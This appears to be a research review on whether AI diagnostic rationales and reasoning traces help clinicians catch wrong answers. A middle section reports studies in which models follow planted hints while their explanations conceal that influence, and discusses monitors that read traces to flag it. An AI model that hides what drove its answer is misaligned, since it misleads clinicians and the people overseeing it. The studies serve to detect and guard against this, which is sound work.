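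Evaluations of AI-written medical text have mostly found more omissions than inventions, although they cover summaries and notes, not arguments for a diagnosis. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 inventions in 147 AI summaries of patient records. It also cites an evaluation of GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits, where the difference was smaller: 47% of summaries contained an omission and 42% an invention. In a hospital pilot that TechTarget describes, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries and noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and inventions in 2%.

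These counts depend heavily on who counts the errors and how. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial AI scribes (programs that draft notes from recorded consultations), found that omissions made up 23.1% of errors, compared with 54–86% in earlier audits. Changing only the instruction to its AI reviewers raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Omissions are common by any count, but it is less certain that they are the most common fault in clinical text.

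Omissions are also hard for AI models to detect, which suggests that human inattention isn't the only reason people miss them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error, and had AI judges score both notes in each pair. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time, depending on their setup. For omissions, the rate was 50–63%, where chance is 50%.

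Fox and colleagues explain this by noting that a checker can look up a sentence about an invented heart tracing, but a missing blood pressure leaves no sentence to look up, so the checker has to work out whether anything is missing. Rewording the instructions and letting judges vote did not produce usable detection. It helped to have the AI list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note, but the better of two methods that did this still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes.

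The same change of direction could help a doctor, who would start from the notes and check whether the rationale accounts for each important finding.

Checking a rationale for omissions takes much longer than checking its steps. In the hospital admissions that Lin and colleagues studied, the notes contained about 580 sentences per patient. An emergency department's notes on a new arrival are usually shorter, but reading all of them and judging what matters is a large part of making the diagnosis. If checking for omissions takes nearly as long as diagnosing the patient, the rationale loses the speed advantage that was supposed to help clinicians catch wrong answers.

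### Confident and hedged wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the rationales without changing their content. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones "clearly" and "definitely". People reported errors 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. After adjusting for the kind of fault, confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed with tone.

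The percentages for tone appear to include the clean rationales, because detection of the three kinds of fault alone averaged 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less likely to report errors in any rationale, which would be an improvement for the clean ones. However, the drop was largest for omissions, so fewer false alarms are unlikely to explain all of it.

A confident statement such as "This is clearly a heart attack" could likewise discourage a doctor from looking for a fault. But participants' agreement with the verdict stayed the same in the experiment, so it doesn't show that confident wording makes people accept more wrong answers. Most participants had their own opinion of the verdict, which the tone was unlikely to change. A doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis might be easier to sway.

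Confident wording is common. In a sample of outputs from the six models, roughly 35–50% of texts contained words expressing certainty, and 24–48% contained hedges.

### From moral judgements to diagnoses

Doctors would have an advantage over Park's participants, who were not clinicians. A doctor who knows that dissection can cause a difference in blood pressure between the arms may look for both readings, whatever the rationale contains. But a doctor may also have to search for the evidence across several screens while other patients wait, whereas Park's participants had it all in one picture and a line or two of text.

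The experiment also told people to consider whether the reasoning contained an error. Hardly anyone asks doctors to do this when they read an AI's answer, so they may search less and miss more errors. For omissions, the wording of the question could instead have lowered detection, because a person who noticed a gap might still have answered no if nothing in the text was false. Park and colleagues add that some of the deleted steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating.

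AI models were very sensitive to how the question was worded. An AI checker given the same question as the participants caught 31% of omissions. When the researchers added definitions of the three kinds of fault, it caught 79%. With both prompts, it wrongly flagged 20% of the rationales that had no fault. When they told it specifically to look for missing premises, it caught 90% of omissions but wrongly flagged 50% of the faultless rationales. A doctor who treats every missing finding as suspicious could also raise false alarms, and order scans for patients who don't need them.

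Park and colleagues deleted sentences that supported the verdict, which weakened the argument and left a gap that a careful reader could notice. The rationales for the heart attack and the panic attack instead leave out evidence against their conclusions, which makes the arguments look stronger. Readers might well catch this kind of omission less often than the 39.4% in this experiment, but Park and colleagues did not test it.

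### Clinicians looking for errors

Direct evidence on clinicians is limited. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or evaluations of models. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's commentary (Ashoo, 2026), points out that there is little direct evidence on whether physicians can spot a wrong conclusion when every source cited for it is accurate.

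*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) is the closest match to a doctor reading a diagnostic rationale. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o 386 questions from a medical exam. It gave 74 wrong answers and 13 correct answers with flawed explanations, for a total of 87 flawed responses. The researchers then asked 137 trainee general practitioners in China to judge the answers and explanations in a set of responses, half of them flawed, without looking anything up.

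The readers accepted 86% of the sound responses but rejected only 26% of the flawed ones. Their overall accuracy was 55%, compared with the 50% they would have scored by accepting every response. They were least accurate on questions about clinical cases, where ChatGPT-4o also did worst, answering 44.2% correctly.

The statistic d′ ("d-prime") measures how well someone can tell flawed text from sound text, regardless of how readily they call text flawed. It is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart. The trainees averaged 0.39, and a person with that score and no bias toward either answer would be right about 58% of the time. The detection rates that Park and colleagues report correspond to a d′ of about 0.75 for omissions and 1.5 for contradictions. To reject a wrong exam answer, the trainees needed to know the right one or see why the explanation failed, and many may not have known enough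 medicine to do either. Their lower score therefore doesn't show that they read less carefully than the public. But doctors are also most likely to consult an AI when they lack that knowledge.

The study had no group that saw the answers without explanations. The trainees might have rejected even fewer wrong answers without them, or more.

Clinicians did better when they could compare the AI's text with its source. In a preliminary study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, clinicians carried out 75 reviews of AI-written summaries with the source text in front of them. They found 50.4% of the omissions unaided, and 60.3% when software highlighted source passages that the summary might have missed. They overlooked some omissions even when the software had highlighted the relevant sentence, and counting those as found brings the total to 79.0%.

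Some of those misses may be differences of opinion about what belongs in a summary. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions. The researchers looked for the same items in notes that six physicians had written by hand. The physicians had left them out in 21 of 36 notes, which suggests that many of the omissions didn't matter much. Leaving out a blood pressure that points to a dissection matters far more, but a simple count of omissions gives it the same weight as a minor one.

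The same audit found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced did not. This fits the idea that inventions are easier to catch, but it is only one error, and a physician would easily notice that there was no splint.

Clinicians can also miss invented statements when they edit AI drafts. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of hospital stays, some drafted by an AI and some by physicians. Senior physicians then rated the edited AI drafts as containing more invented or distorted statements than the edited physician drafts, by about 1 point on a 10-point scale. Most of these errors were minor, and many came from awkward language or events in the wrong order.

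In all of these studies, clinicians were reviewing or editing text, so checking it was their task. The trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training came closer to ordinary use. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they chose, which about 70% did. Ashoo gives the diagnostic reasoning scores as 76% for physicians whose version contained planted errors and 90% for those whose version did not. These scores can't show how many errors the physicians noticed, but if they had noticed and discounted nearly all of them, the two groups should have scored about the same.

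### An experiment that could settle the point

None of these studies shows whether clinicians are more likely to reject a wrong diagnosis when it comes with a visibly flawed rationale than when it comes alone. Researchers could test this by giving four groups of clinicians the full notes from cases that a current model gets wrong, along with the same wrong diagnosis. One group would see no rationale. The second would see a rationale that omits the main evidence against the diagnosis, the third one that contradicts itself, and the fourth one that contains an invented finding. Most of the other cases should come with right answers, as they would in a hospital, because clinicians who see errors often will start looking for them.

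The researchers should not mention faults until the clinicians have committed to a diagnosis and a next step. They could then ask the clinicians to mark anything wrong with the rationale. This would separate clinicians who missed the fault from those who saw it and accepted the diagnosis anyway. The two groups need different kinds of help.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong diagnoses from 50% to 40%, it would need about 385 independent judgements per group. Judgements by the same clinician are not independent, so it would need more than that in practice. The step-by-step group in the radiology trial made only 92 judgements of wrong diagnoses, on four cases.

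If clinicians use rationales to check answers, they should accept the wrong diagnosis less often when the rationale contains a contradiction or an invented detail. If rationales mainly persuade them, they should accept it more often with all three versions. A mixed result seems more likely than either, in which clinicians accept the wrong diagnosis less often when the fault is visible and more often when the rationale omits something.

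In that case, the overall effect would depend on how often each kind of fault accompanies a wrong answer. Suppose that a visible fault lowers acceptance of a wrong diagnosis by 15 points and a rationale whose only fault is an omission raises it by 10. If v is the share of wrong answers that come with a visible fault, the two effects cancel when:

v × 15 = (1 − v) × 10

v = 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4

With these invented numbers, rationales would reduce overreliance only if more than 40% of wrong answers had a rationale with a visible fault. A hospital would need to measure that share for its own system, and again after each update, because a newer model's rationales might contain fewer contradictions but still omit the finding that matters.

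## What a model's reasoning trace reveals and how readers take it

A doctor can check every step of a rationale against the patient's notes and still not learn what led the model to its answer. Suppose a triage nurse had written "probably a panic attack" in the breathless woman's record, and this phrase tipped the AI towards its diagnosis, but the five steps listed only her age, her clear lungs and her earlier panic attacks. The doctor would take the diagnosis for a second opinion, although the AI had largely repeated the nurse's.

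A reasoning trace might expose this, because the model generates it before the answer. That depends on how closely the trace follows the computation behind the answer and how readers interpret it.

### How a trace comes about

A language model generates text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text so far. When a model writes a reasoning trace first, its final answer depends on the trace as well as the question. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical purpose of the trace as giving the model more space for intermediate computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the squares of those sides add up to 169, then that the third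 side is 13 cm, then that the perimeter is 30 cm. Each result is already in the text when the next step needs it. In a diagnosis, the model could write out the findings and several possible diseases before choosing one.

A reasoning trace can improve a model's answer without describing everything that produced it. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives a triangle's third side as 16 cm, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. The correct number must have come from outside the written steps. In another of their examples, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended at 4, but measurements of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

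On medical exam questions, a model's written steps may have little effect on its answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models, most of them small. They changed clinically important words in the questions, such as "acute" to "chronic" in a question about mountain sickness. After that change, one model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, 72.9% of such changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer. Damaging the steps left accuracy almost unchanged in most models, and the typical model did about as well with no written reasoning.

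These results are less damning than they look. The model often had good reason to keep its answer, since two clinicians reviewed a sample of the changes and found the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of them. The model also still had the question when the researchers damaged the steps, so it could solve it again from scratch. And a multiple-choice question that mostly tests recall may not need intermediate steps, though a difficult case might.

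In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, and required each step of the rationale to quote a phrase from the question. When they blanked out the evidence for one step, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. They took this as a sign that the models were justifying answers they would have given anyway. But a good diagnosis usually rests on several findings. A doctor who suspects a clot because of a swollen calf, chest pain and low oxygen would still suspect it if one of those findings were missing.

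Afolabi and colleagues also write that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, yet accuracy fell slightly for all three models. Both can be true because they calculated the rate of help only among the few questions each model had first got wrong.

### The hint test

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

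Barez and colleagues describe two influential experiments. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts in which the correct answer to every example question was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on new questions where it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put an answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged that answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

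Many researchers still treat traces as a record of how a model reasons. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on step-by-step reasoning, and 14 of the 35 medical papers treated the trace this way.

When Afolabi and colleagues repeated the positional trick with newer models, the three commercial models wrongly picked B in only 1–2% of cases. But when given a wrong explicit hint, such as "The correct answer is option B", the models chose the hinted option 74–85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while those of ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Claude still followed wrong hints about as often as the others.

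Afolabi and colleagues could read only the explanation that each model wrote for the user. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared this kind of explanation with the underlying trace. The study used two open models, whose full traces anyone can read, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose trace is hidden. Each question came with misleading context, either a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct or an invented clinical claim supporting that option.

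The bare assertion misled all three models more often than the invented claim did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time with the assertion and 21% with the invented claim. In a subset of 1,153 questions, the open models' traces mentioned the misleading addition 81–98% of the time, but the final responses mentioned it much less often. The middle two columns below show the share of responses that never mentioned the addition multiplied by the share that adopted the wrong option.

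| Model | Silent about the assertion | Misled by the assertion and silent | Misled by the invented claim and silent | Silent about the invented claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (open) | 73% | 64% | 1% | 10% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 93% | 67% | 8% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 53% | 1% | 52% |

If this pattern holds in hospitals, a false finding in the notes that affected the answer would usually appear in the rationale, where a doctor could check it. A colleague's unsupported diagnosis would usually not appear there, even if it had affected the answer. Attributing the assertion to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 points, while attributing it to the patient raised the rate by only 4. The nurse's note about a panic attack may therefore be the kind of hint that misleads a model, though real records are much messier than one sentence added to an exam question.

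Linzmayer and Elhadad's 81–98% and Yanda Chen's 25% and 39% were measured differently, so comparing them doesn't show that traces have become more faithful. The usual hint test counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad counted every case, including those in which the model rejected the hint, and they counted a trace as disclosing an invented claim even if it merely repeated the claim.

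### When a trace leaves out the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test treats incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model performs a huge number of operations at once, so any account of them in a few sentences must omit some. A trace could accurately describe part of the process without mentioning the hint.

Most of the models tested were small, and the questions covered general knowledge. Over 16 attempts at the same question, the chance that at least one trace mentioned a hint from a "Stanford professor" rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for two others. Traces almost never mentioned hints hidden in formatting or background data, even after many attempts. This suggests that some omissions happen by chance and others are systematic.

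Linzmayer and Elhadad found that a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning it. They took 40 traces from R1-14B that had reached the wrong answer but never referred to the hint, and cut each one off at various points. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, added the opening part of the trace, and let it finish. When the hints were invented claims, the typical trace made the wrong answer at least 50% likely about a third of the way through. When they were bare assertions, this happened about 70% of the way through. The written steps had therefore helped to produce the wrong answer, not only to justify it afterwards. The comparison had no control group of ordinary traces, so the later point for assertions may only reflect how late models normally commit to an answer.

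For a doctor, an incomplete rationale can be as serious a problem as an unfaithful one. The doctor sees only one rationale, not 16, and nothing on the screen shows that it omits something that influenced the model's answer.

### Faithful reasoning and sound medicine

Faithfulness is separate from medical soundness. If a model ruled out a clot because the woman's lungs sounded clear and gave that reason in its trace, the trace would be faithful but medically wrong. A doctor who knows that lungs often sound clear despite a clot could reject it. If the model instead took the correct diagnosis from a referral letter and justified it with her swollen calf and contraceptive pill, the rationale would be unfaithful but medically sound. The doctor could still examine the calf and order a scan.

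The same holds for Fok and Weld's maze, where a person can check the drawn path regardless of how the AI found it. Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, but they likewise note that it may still help a reader check the answer. They did not test whether a decorative trace misleads anyone.

An unfaithful rationale becomes a problem when the doctor uses it to decide how much weight to give the AI's opinion as independent evidence, or to predict when the system will fail. If a hospital found that the AI relied on triage notes, it could remove them from the input. With only the rationales, it might wrongly conclude that the AI relied too heavily on clear lungs.

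Tests of clinical reasoning in models rarely measure faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasoning reflects what led to the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest gap in such tests. Human ratings of medical quality don't measure faithfulness either. In a study by Afolabi and colleagues, five physicians rated the three commercial models' answers to 30 patient questions and flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of ratings for each model. Yet on a different task, the same models had concealed the influence of wrong hints in most cases.

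### Raw traces and tidy summaries

A reader who sees a raw trace switch from a clot to a panic attack and back might reasonably trust the answer less. The leading companies mostly show summaries, so if such hesitation does serve as a warning, users of those products may miss it.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several explanation formats on people who could follow the subject but usually couldn't solve the problems. They gave high school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

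| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only for right answers. People who saw the raw trace accepted more right answers than people who saw no reasoning, but accepted wrong ones at the same rate. People who saw the summary accepted wrong answers no more often than those who saw the raw trace. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so differences of up to about 13 points could easily be chance, and the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of either format.

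The ratings partly support the idea that untidy reasoning can warn readers of a wrong answer. In 43.5% of cases, readers said the raw trace had not helped them understand the answer, and they accepted only 36% of those answers. They accepted 87% when they found the trace helpful. The published rates imply that 56% of the answers were wrong when the trace seemed unhelpful and 45% when it seemed helpful. A confusing trace was therefore a weak sign of a wrong answer, and readers reacted to it much more strongly than the difference in error rates justified.

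Length also limits what a busy reader can get from a raw trace. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned long traces into an editable tree of topics. Its 16 participants reported more control and more confidence in their decisions than with a plainer display. Greater confidence would be harmful if the answer were wrong, and those ratings can't show whether people rejected more wrong answers.

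### When the reader knows something the AI does not

Doctors often know things that the AI does not, such as how a patient looks or what a relative said. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning leads people to neglect this kind of knowledge.

Researchers asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates, each once before and once after seeing advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They earned money for each correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the other two ratings in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told participants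 that the AI did not have this rating.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra human knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Improvement in accuracy from extra knowledge | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

People in all three groups made better decisions with the extra rating, but those who saw reasoning improved less. Neither committing to an answer first nor the explicit warning about what the AI lacked prevented this. In the emergency department, a doctor who has noticed the woman's swollen calf might likewise give it less weight after reading five steps that omit it.

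The effect was modest, and the gap in improvement somewhat overstates it. Visible reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, which left them less room to improve later. The rise of about four points in agreement with the AI is a better measure, although it includes agreement with the AI's right answers.

The experiment also tested edited reasoning rather than raw traces. A language model streamlined Gemini's reasoning, which probably removed any false starts that might have made readers more cautious. The extensive display gave three lines of reasoning that all led to the recommendation, and the brief display gave only the first. Adding the other two made almost no difference.

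### Physicians who preferred the trace of an inaccurate model

Some newer systems, which developers call agentic, search the literature, examine parts of an image or run a clinical calculator while generating their reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), Yan, Fang and colleagues asked three physicians to compare the traces that OpenAI's o3 produced with and without these tools on 315 cases that included medical images.

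In one case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a heart rate of 194. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, a standard treatment. With tools, it considered adenosine, then searched a guideline, found that the drug was dangerous for someone with her asthma, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician could check that correction against the guideline, even if the trace omitted some of the model's reasons for making it.

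The physicians preferred the trace with tools in 265 of the 315 cases (84.1%), but the model answered correctly in only 34.9% of cases, or about 110. Even if the physicians preferred the trace in all of those, at least 155 of the 265 preferred traces must have led to a wrong answer. The scoring was also generous, because an answer could name up to five possibilities and counted as right if one of them was correct.

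The physicians were comparing two traces, so their preferences do not mean that they believed 155 wrong answers. The model without tools was right even less often, in about 22% of cases. When both models were wrong, a physician could sensibly prefer the trace that cited a real guideline.

In a separate task, the physicians ranked final answers from three models by how willing they were to adopt them. They put the tool-using model first in about 105 of the 110 cases it got right and in 49 of the 205 it got wrong (23.9%). Yan and colleagues call the 49 cases over-reliance. But the physicians had to put one model first even if they would have rejected all three, so the 23.9% doesn't measure how often they would have acted on a wrong answer.

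The physicians' reasons suggest that visible corrections do not always make readers more cautious. In about a quarter of the cases where physicians preferred the trace with tools, their main reason was that the model had corrected itself. When they rejected that trace, the most common reason was circular or excessive reasoning. A correction may reassure physicians if it leads to a clear conclusion and raise doubts if it doesn't. Neither reaction necessarily matches the accuracy of the answer.

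### Whether clinicians should see the reasoning

Lack and colleagues argue that developers and users should stop asking models to give clinicians reasons for their answers. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble a person thinking, and they make the system look like something a doctor could delegate a judgement to. That resemblance alone does not make people defer to the system; they must also believe that it knows more than they do. The paper cites an earlier study in which an AI's explanation contradicted established medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

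They also warn that people may generalise too far. A doctor who has seen a system detect pneumonia well may assume it is good at diagnosis in general, particularly if it appears to reason like a colleague. Faithful traces would not solve this, because a doctor could read an accurate account of how a model reached a wrong answer and still accept the answer. Lack and colleagues argue that trust should rest on the kind of evidence that supports a drug. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown which patients benefit.

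The comparison with drugs is a persuasive argument about which systems a hospital should buy. It is less helpful to a doctor with one patient, who needs to know whether this answer is wrong. A trial might show that the AI is right 90% of the time without showing that a nurse's note swayed its answer today.

The evidence that visible reasoning makes people accept wrong answers is also more mixed than Lack and colleagues suggest. The Wuhan experiment supports their claim. But radiologists who saw step-by-step output adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a shorter answer, and in the exam experiment, seeing the raw traces did not make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Lack and colleagues base their argument on other people's studies and did not run an experiment themselves.

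The best reply to them comes from Linzmayer and Elhadad, who found that a trace can contain warnings that the final response lacks. They had a small language model read either the trace or the response and flag answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. They set the threshold so that the small model wrongly flagged 5% of answers given without a misleading hint.

The checker caught 46% of the misled answers when it read OSS-120B's trace, and 78% once the researchers had described what to look for. With only the final responses, it caught at most 32% for any model. Linzmayer and Elhadad conclude that a company's decision to withhold traces affects the safety of every clinical product built on its models.

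The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear. Lack and colleagues accept that traces can help with accuracy and monitoring, but object to showing reasons to users. A hospital could have software read the full trace and alert the doctor only when it finds signs of outside influence. The doctor would get the warning without reading several pages of text that sounds like a colleague thinking aloud.

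Such a checker would probably do worse in a hospital than in this experiment. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested their guidance on the same data they had studied to write it. They also gave the checker a clean copy of each case, which made invented claims easy to spot. In a hospital, a nurse's mistaken note would be part of the record that both the model and the checker received.

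## Whether clinical expertise protects the reader

The largest experiment on this question seems to confirm what most people would expect, that doctors are harder to mislead than patients. However, the doctors in it found the task so hard that they had few right answers for bad advice to overturn. The expectation rests on doctors' medical knowledge. A patient who reads five steps leading to "panic attack" has little to compare them with, while a doctor knows how blood clots present and may notice what the steps leave out.

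### Skin photographs and four kinds of AI output

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested lay people, medical students and primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. (A different Xu and colleagues studied decorative reasoning.) *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. Columbia DBMI reports that version's main figures for lay people, and they match the preprint's.

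In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model had classified ten of the 12 correctly. Participants saw the model's prediction with one of four additions: a confidence score ("basic"), a heat map, similar images, or a written rationale.

GPT-4V wrote the rationales for diagnoses made by another model. The researchers gave it each photograph with that model's prediction, right or wrong, and told it to list the reasons for the diagnosis. They acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone.

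The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when people who had first answered alone saw the AI's output.

| Output | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written rationales produced both the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong, as the persuasion view predicts. Neither the extra gain over the basic output (4.8 points) nor the extra loss (6.5 points) was statistically significant by itself. But the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly larger with rationales (34.5 points) than with the basic output (23.2 points; p = 0.032). The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that rationales made lay people follow the AI more, and weaker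 evidence about how much harm this did. Rationales still produced the largest overall gain because the AI was usually right. On these figures, they would beat the basic output for any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time.

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, poorly rated text raised accuracy about 11 points more than poorly rated heat maps did, and about 9 points more than poorly rated sets of similar images. When the AI was wrong, highly rated text lowered accuracy about 12 points more than highly rated heat maps did. Kayser and colleagues had found the same danger in text that was mostly correct but supported a wrong finding.

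The rationales rarely contained invented features of the skin. More often, they described real warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. For example, the AI wrongly classified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, and its rationale included the correct observation that the mole's two halves did not match. A lay person could look at the photograph, confirm this and become more confident in the wrong answer.

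### Physicians who seemed immune

The task in the second experiment was much harder. The 153 primary care physicians, who had been in practice for an average of six years, and 320 medical students also saw 12 photographs each, but had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most photographs showed one of four diseases: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like eczema. The rest showed 30 other conditions. On average, the AI was right about 9.5 times out of 12. Participants were recruited online, and screening was imperfect, since at least one person in the physician group gave an age under 18.

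Working alone, the physicians ranked the right disease first in 11.5% of cases, and the AI raised that by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any of the four kinds of output. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall". In Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while non-experts may use the same explanation to form their opinion.

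Zewe also writes that clinicians performed best with a prediction and no explanation. The preprint supports this only weakly. First-choice accuracy rose 25.8 points with the basic output and 17.7 with written rationales, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the basic output to 4.4 in favour of rationales. When any of the physician's three diagnoses could count as correct, heat maps produced the largest gain (48.8 points), ahead of the basic output (45.0). Written rationales came last on both measures, so the preprint provides no evidence that they made physicians more accurate than a prediction alone did.

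Rationales may have helped physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with rationales, compared with 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, the correlation was also higher with rationales than with the other kinds of output. For lay people, rationales had the opposite effect when the AI was wrong.

The correlation, however, shows only that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, not that their confidence was well calibrated. A group that averaged 90% confidence and 33% accuracy could have the same correlation as a group whose confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The correlation without AI may also have been low because most physicians got nearly everything wrong, leaving little variation in accuracy to correlate with confidence.

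### Few right answers to lose

Wrong advice can lower accuracy only by making people abandon right answers. Lay people were right 69.7% of the time before they saw the AI's output, while physicians put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. Because of this floor effect, the physicians' accuracy could not fall much further, however badly the AI misled them.

Suppose that lay people and physicians both give up 30% of their right answers when a wrong prediction comes with a rationale. Suppose also, for simplicity, that both groups are as accurate on the images the AI gets wrong as on the others. Out of 100 wrong predictions, lay people would start with about 70 right answers and lose 21, which is the loss Xu and colleagues observed. Physicians would start with 11 or 12 and lose three or four, so their accuracy would seem almost unaffected even though they were just as easy to mislead.

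The extra harm from a rationale would be even harder to detect. Lay people who saw the basic output lost the equivalent of 21% of their right answers. If physicians lost 21% with the basic output and 30% with a rationale, their accuracy would differ by only about one percentage point. In the experiment, physicians who saw rationales with wrong predictions did 2.8 points better than those who saw the basic output, but the confidence interval runs from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better. The result is compatible with strong protection, but also with rationales overturning most of the physicians' right answers, since a loss of 9.3 points would be most of the 11.5 they started with.

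Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, which makes this worse. Participants were divided among eight groups, so probably only 20 to 25 physicians answered alone first and then saw a written rationale. Together, they would have faced about 50 to 60 wrong predictions and answered six or seven of those cases correctly before seeing the rationale. If two physicians had behaved differently, the estimate could have changed noticeably.

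The physicians could also easily have deferred to the AI in a way that accuracy does not measure, by switching from one wrong diagnosis to another. For example, a physician who sees a photograph of cutaneous T-cell lymphoma might first write "atopic dermatitis", then switch to pityriasis rosea because the AI predicts it. The physician has followed wrong advice, but accuracy does not change because both answers are wrong. This could not happen in the lay experiment, which had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had already given the AI's answer.

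Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's specific wrong diagnosis would be more informative. Some of those switches might not affect a patient whose doctor was already wrong, but others might lead to a harmful treatment or delay a biopsy. Xu and colleagues asked physicians whether they would refer the patient to a dermatologist or for a biopsy, and their answers could help show which switches mattered.

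The physicians were also reluctant to accept good advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but with its help they put the right disease first in only about 33% of cases. Accuracy across all three diagnoses rose by 43.5 points, so they often added the AI's suggestion as a second or third possibility. That may be sensible when a photograph is the only evidence, but it suggests many of them were cautious about the AI's advice in general and not especially good at telling when it was wrong.

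### Deference or lack of skill

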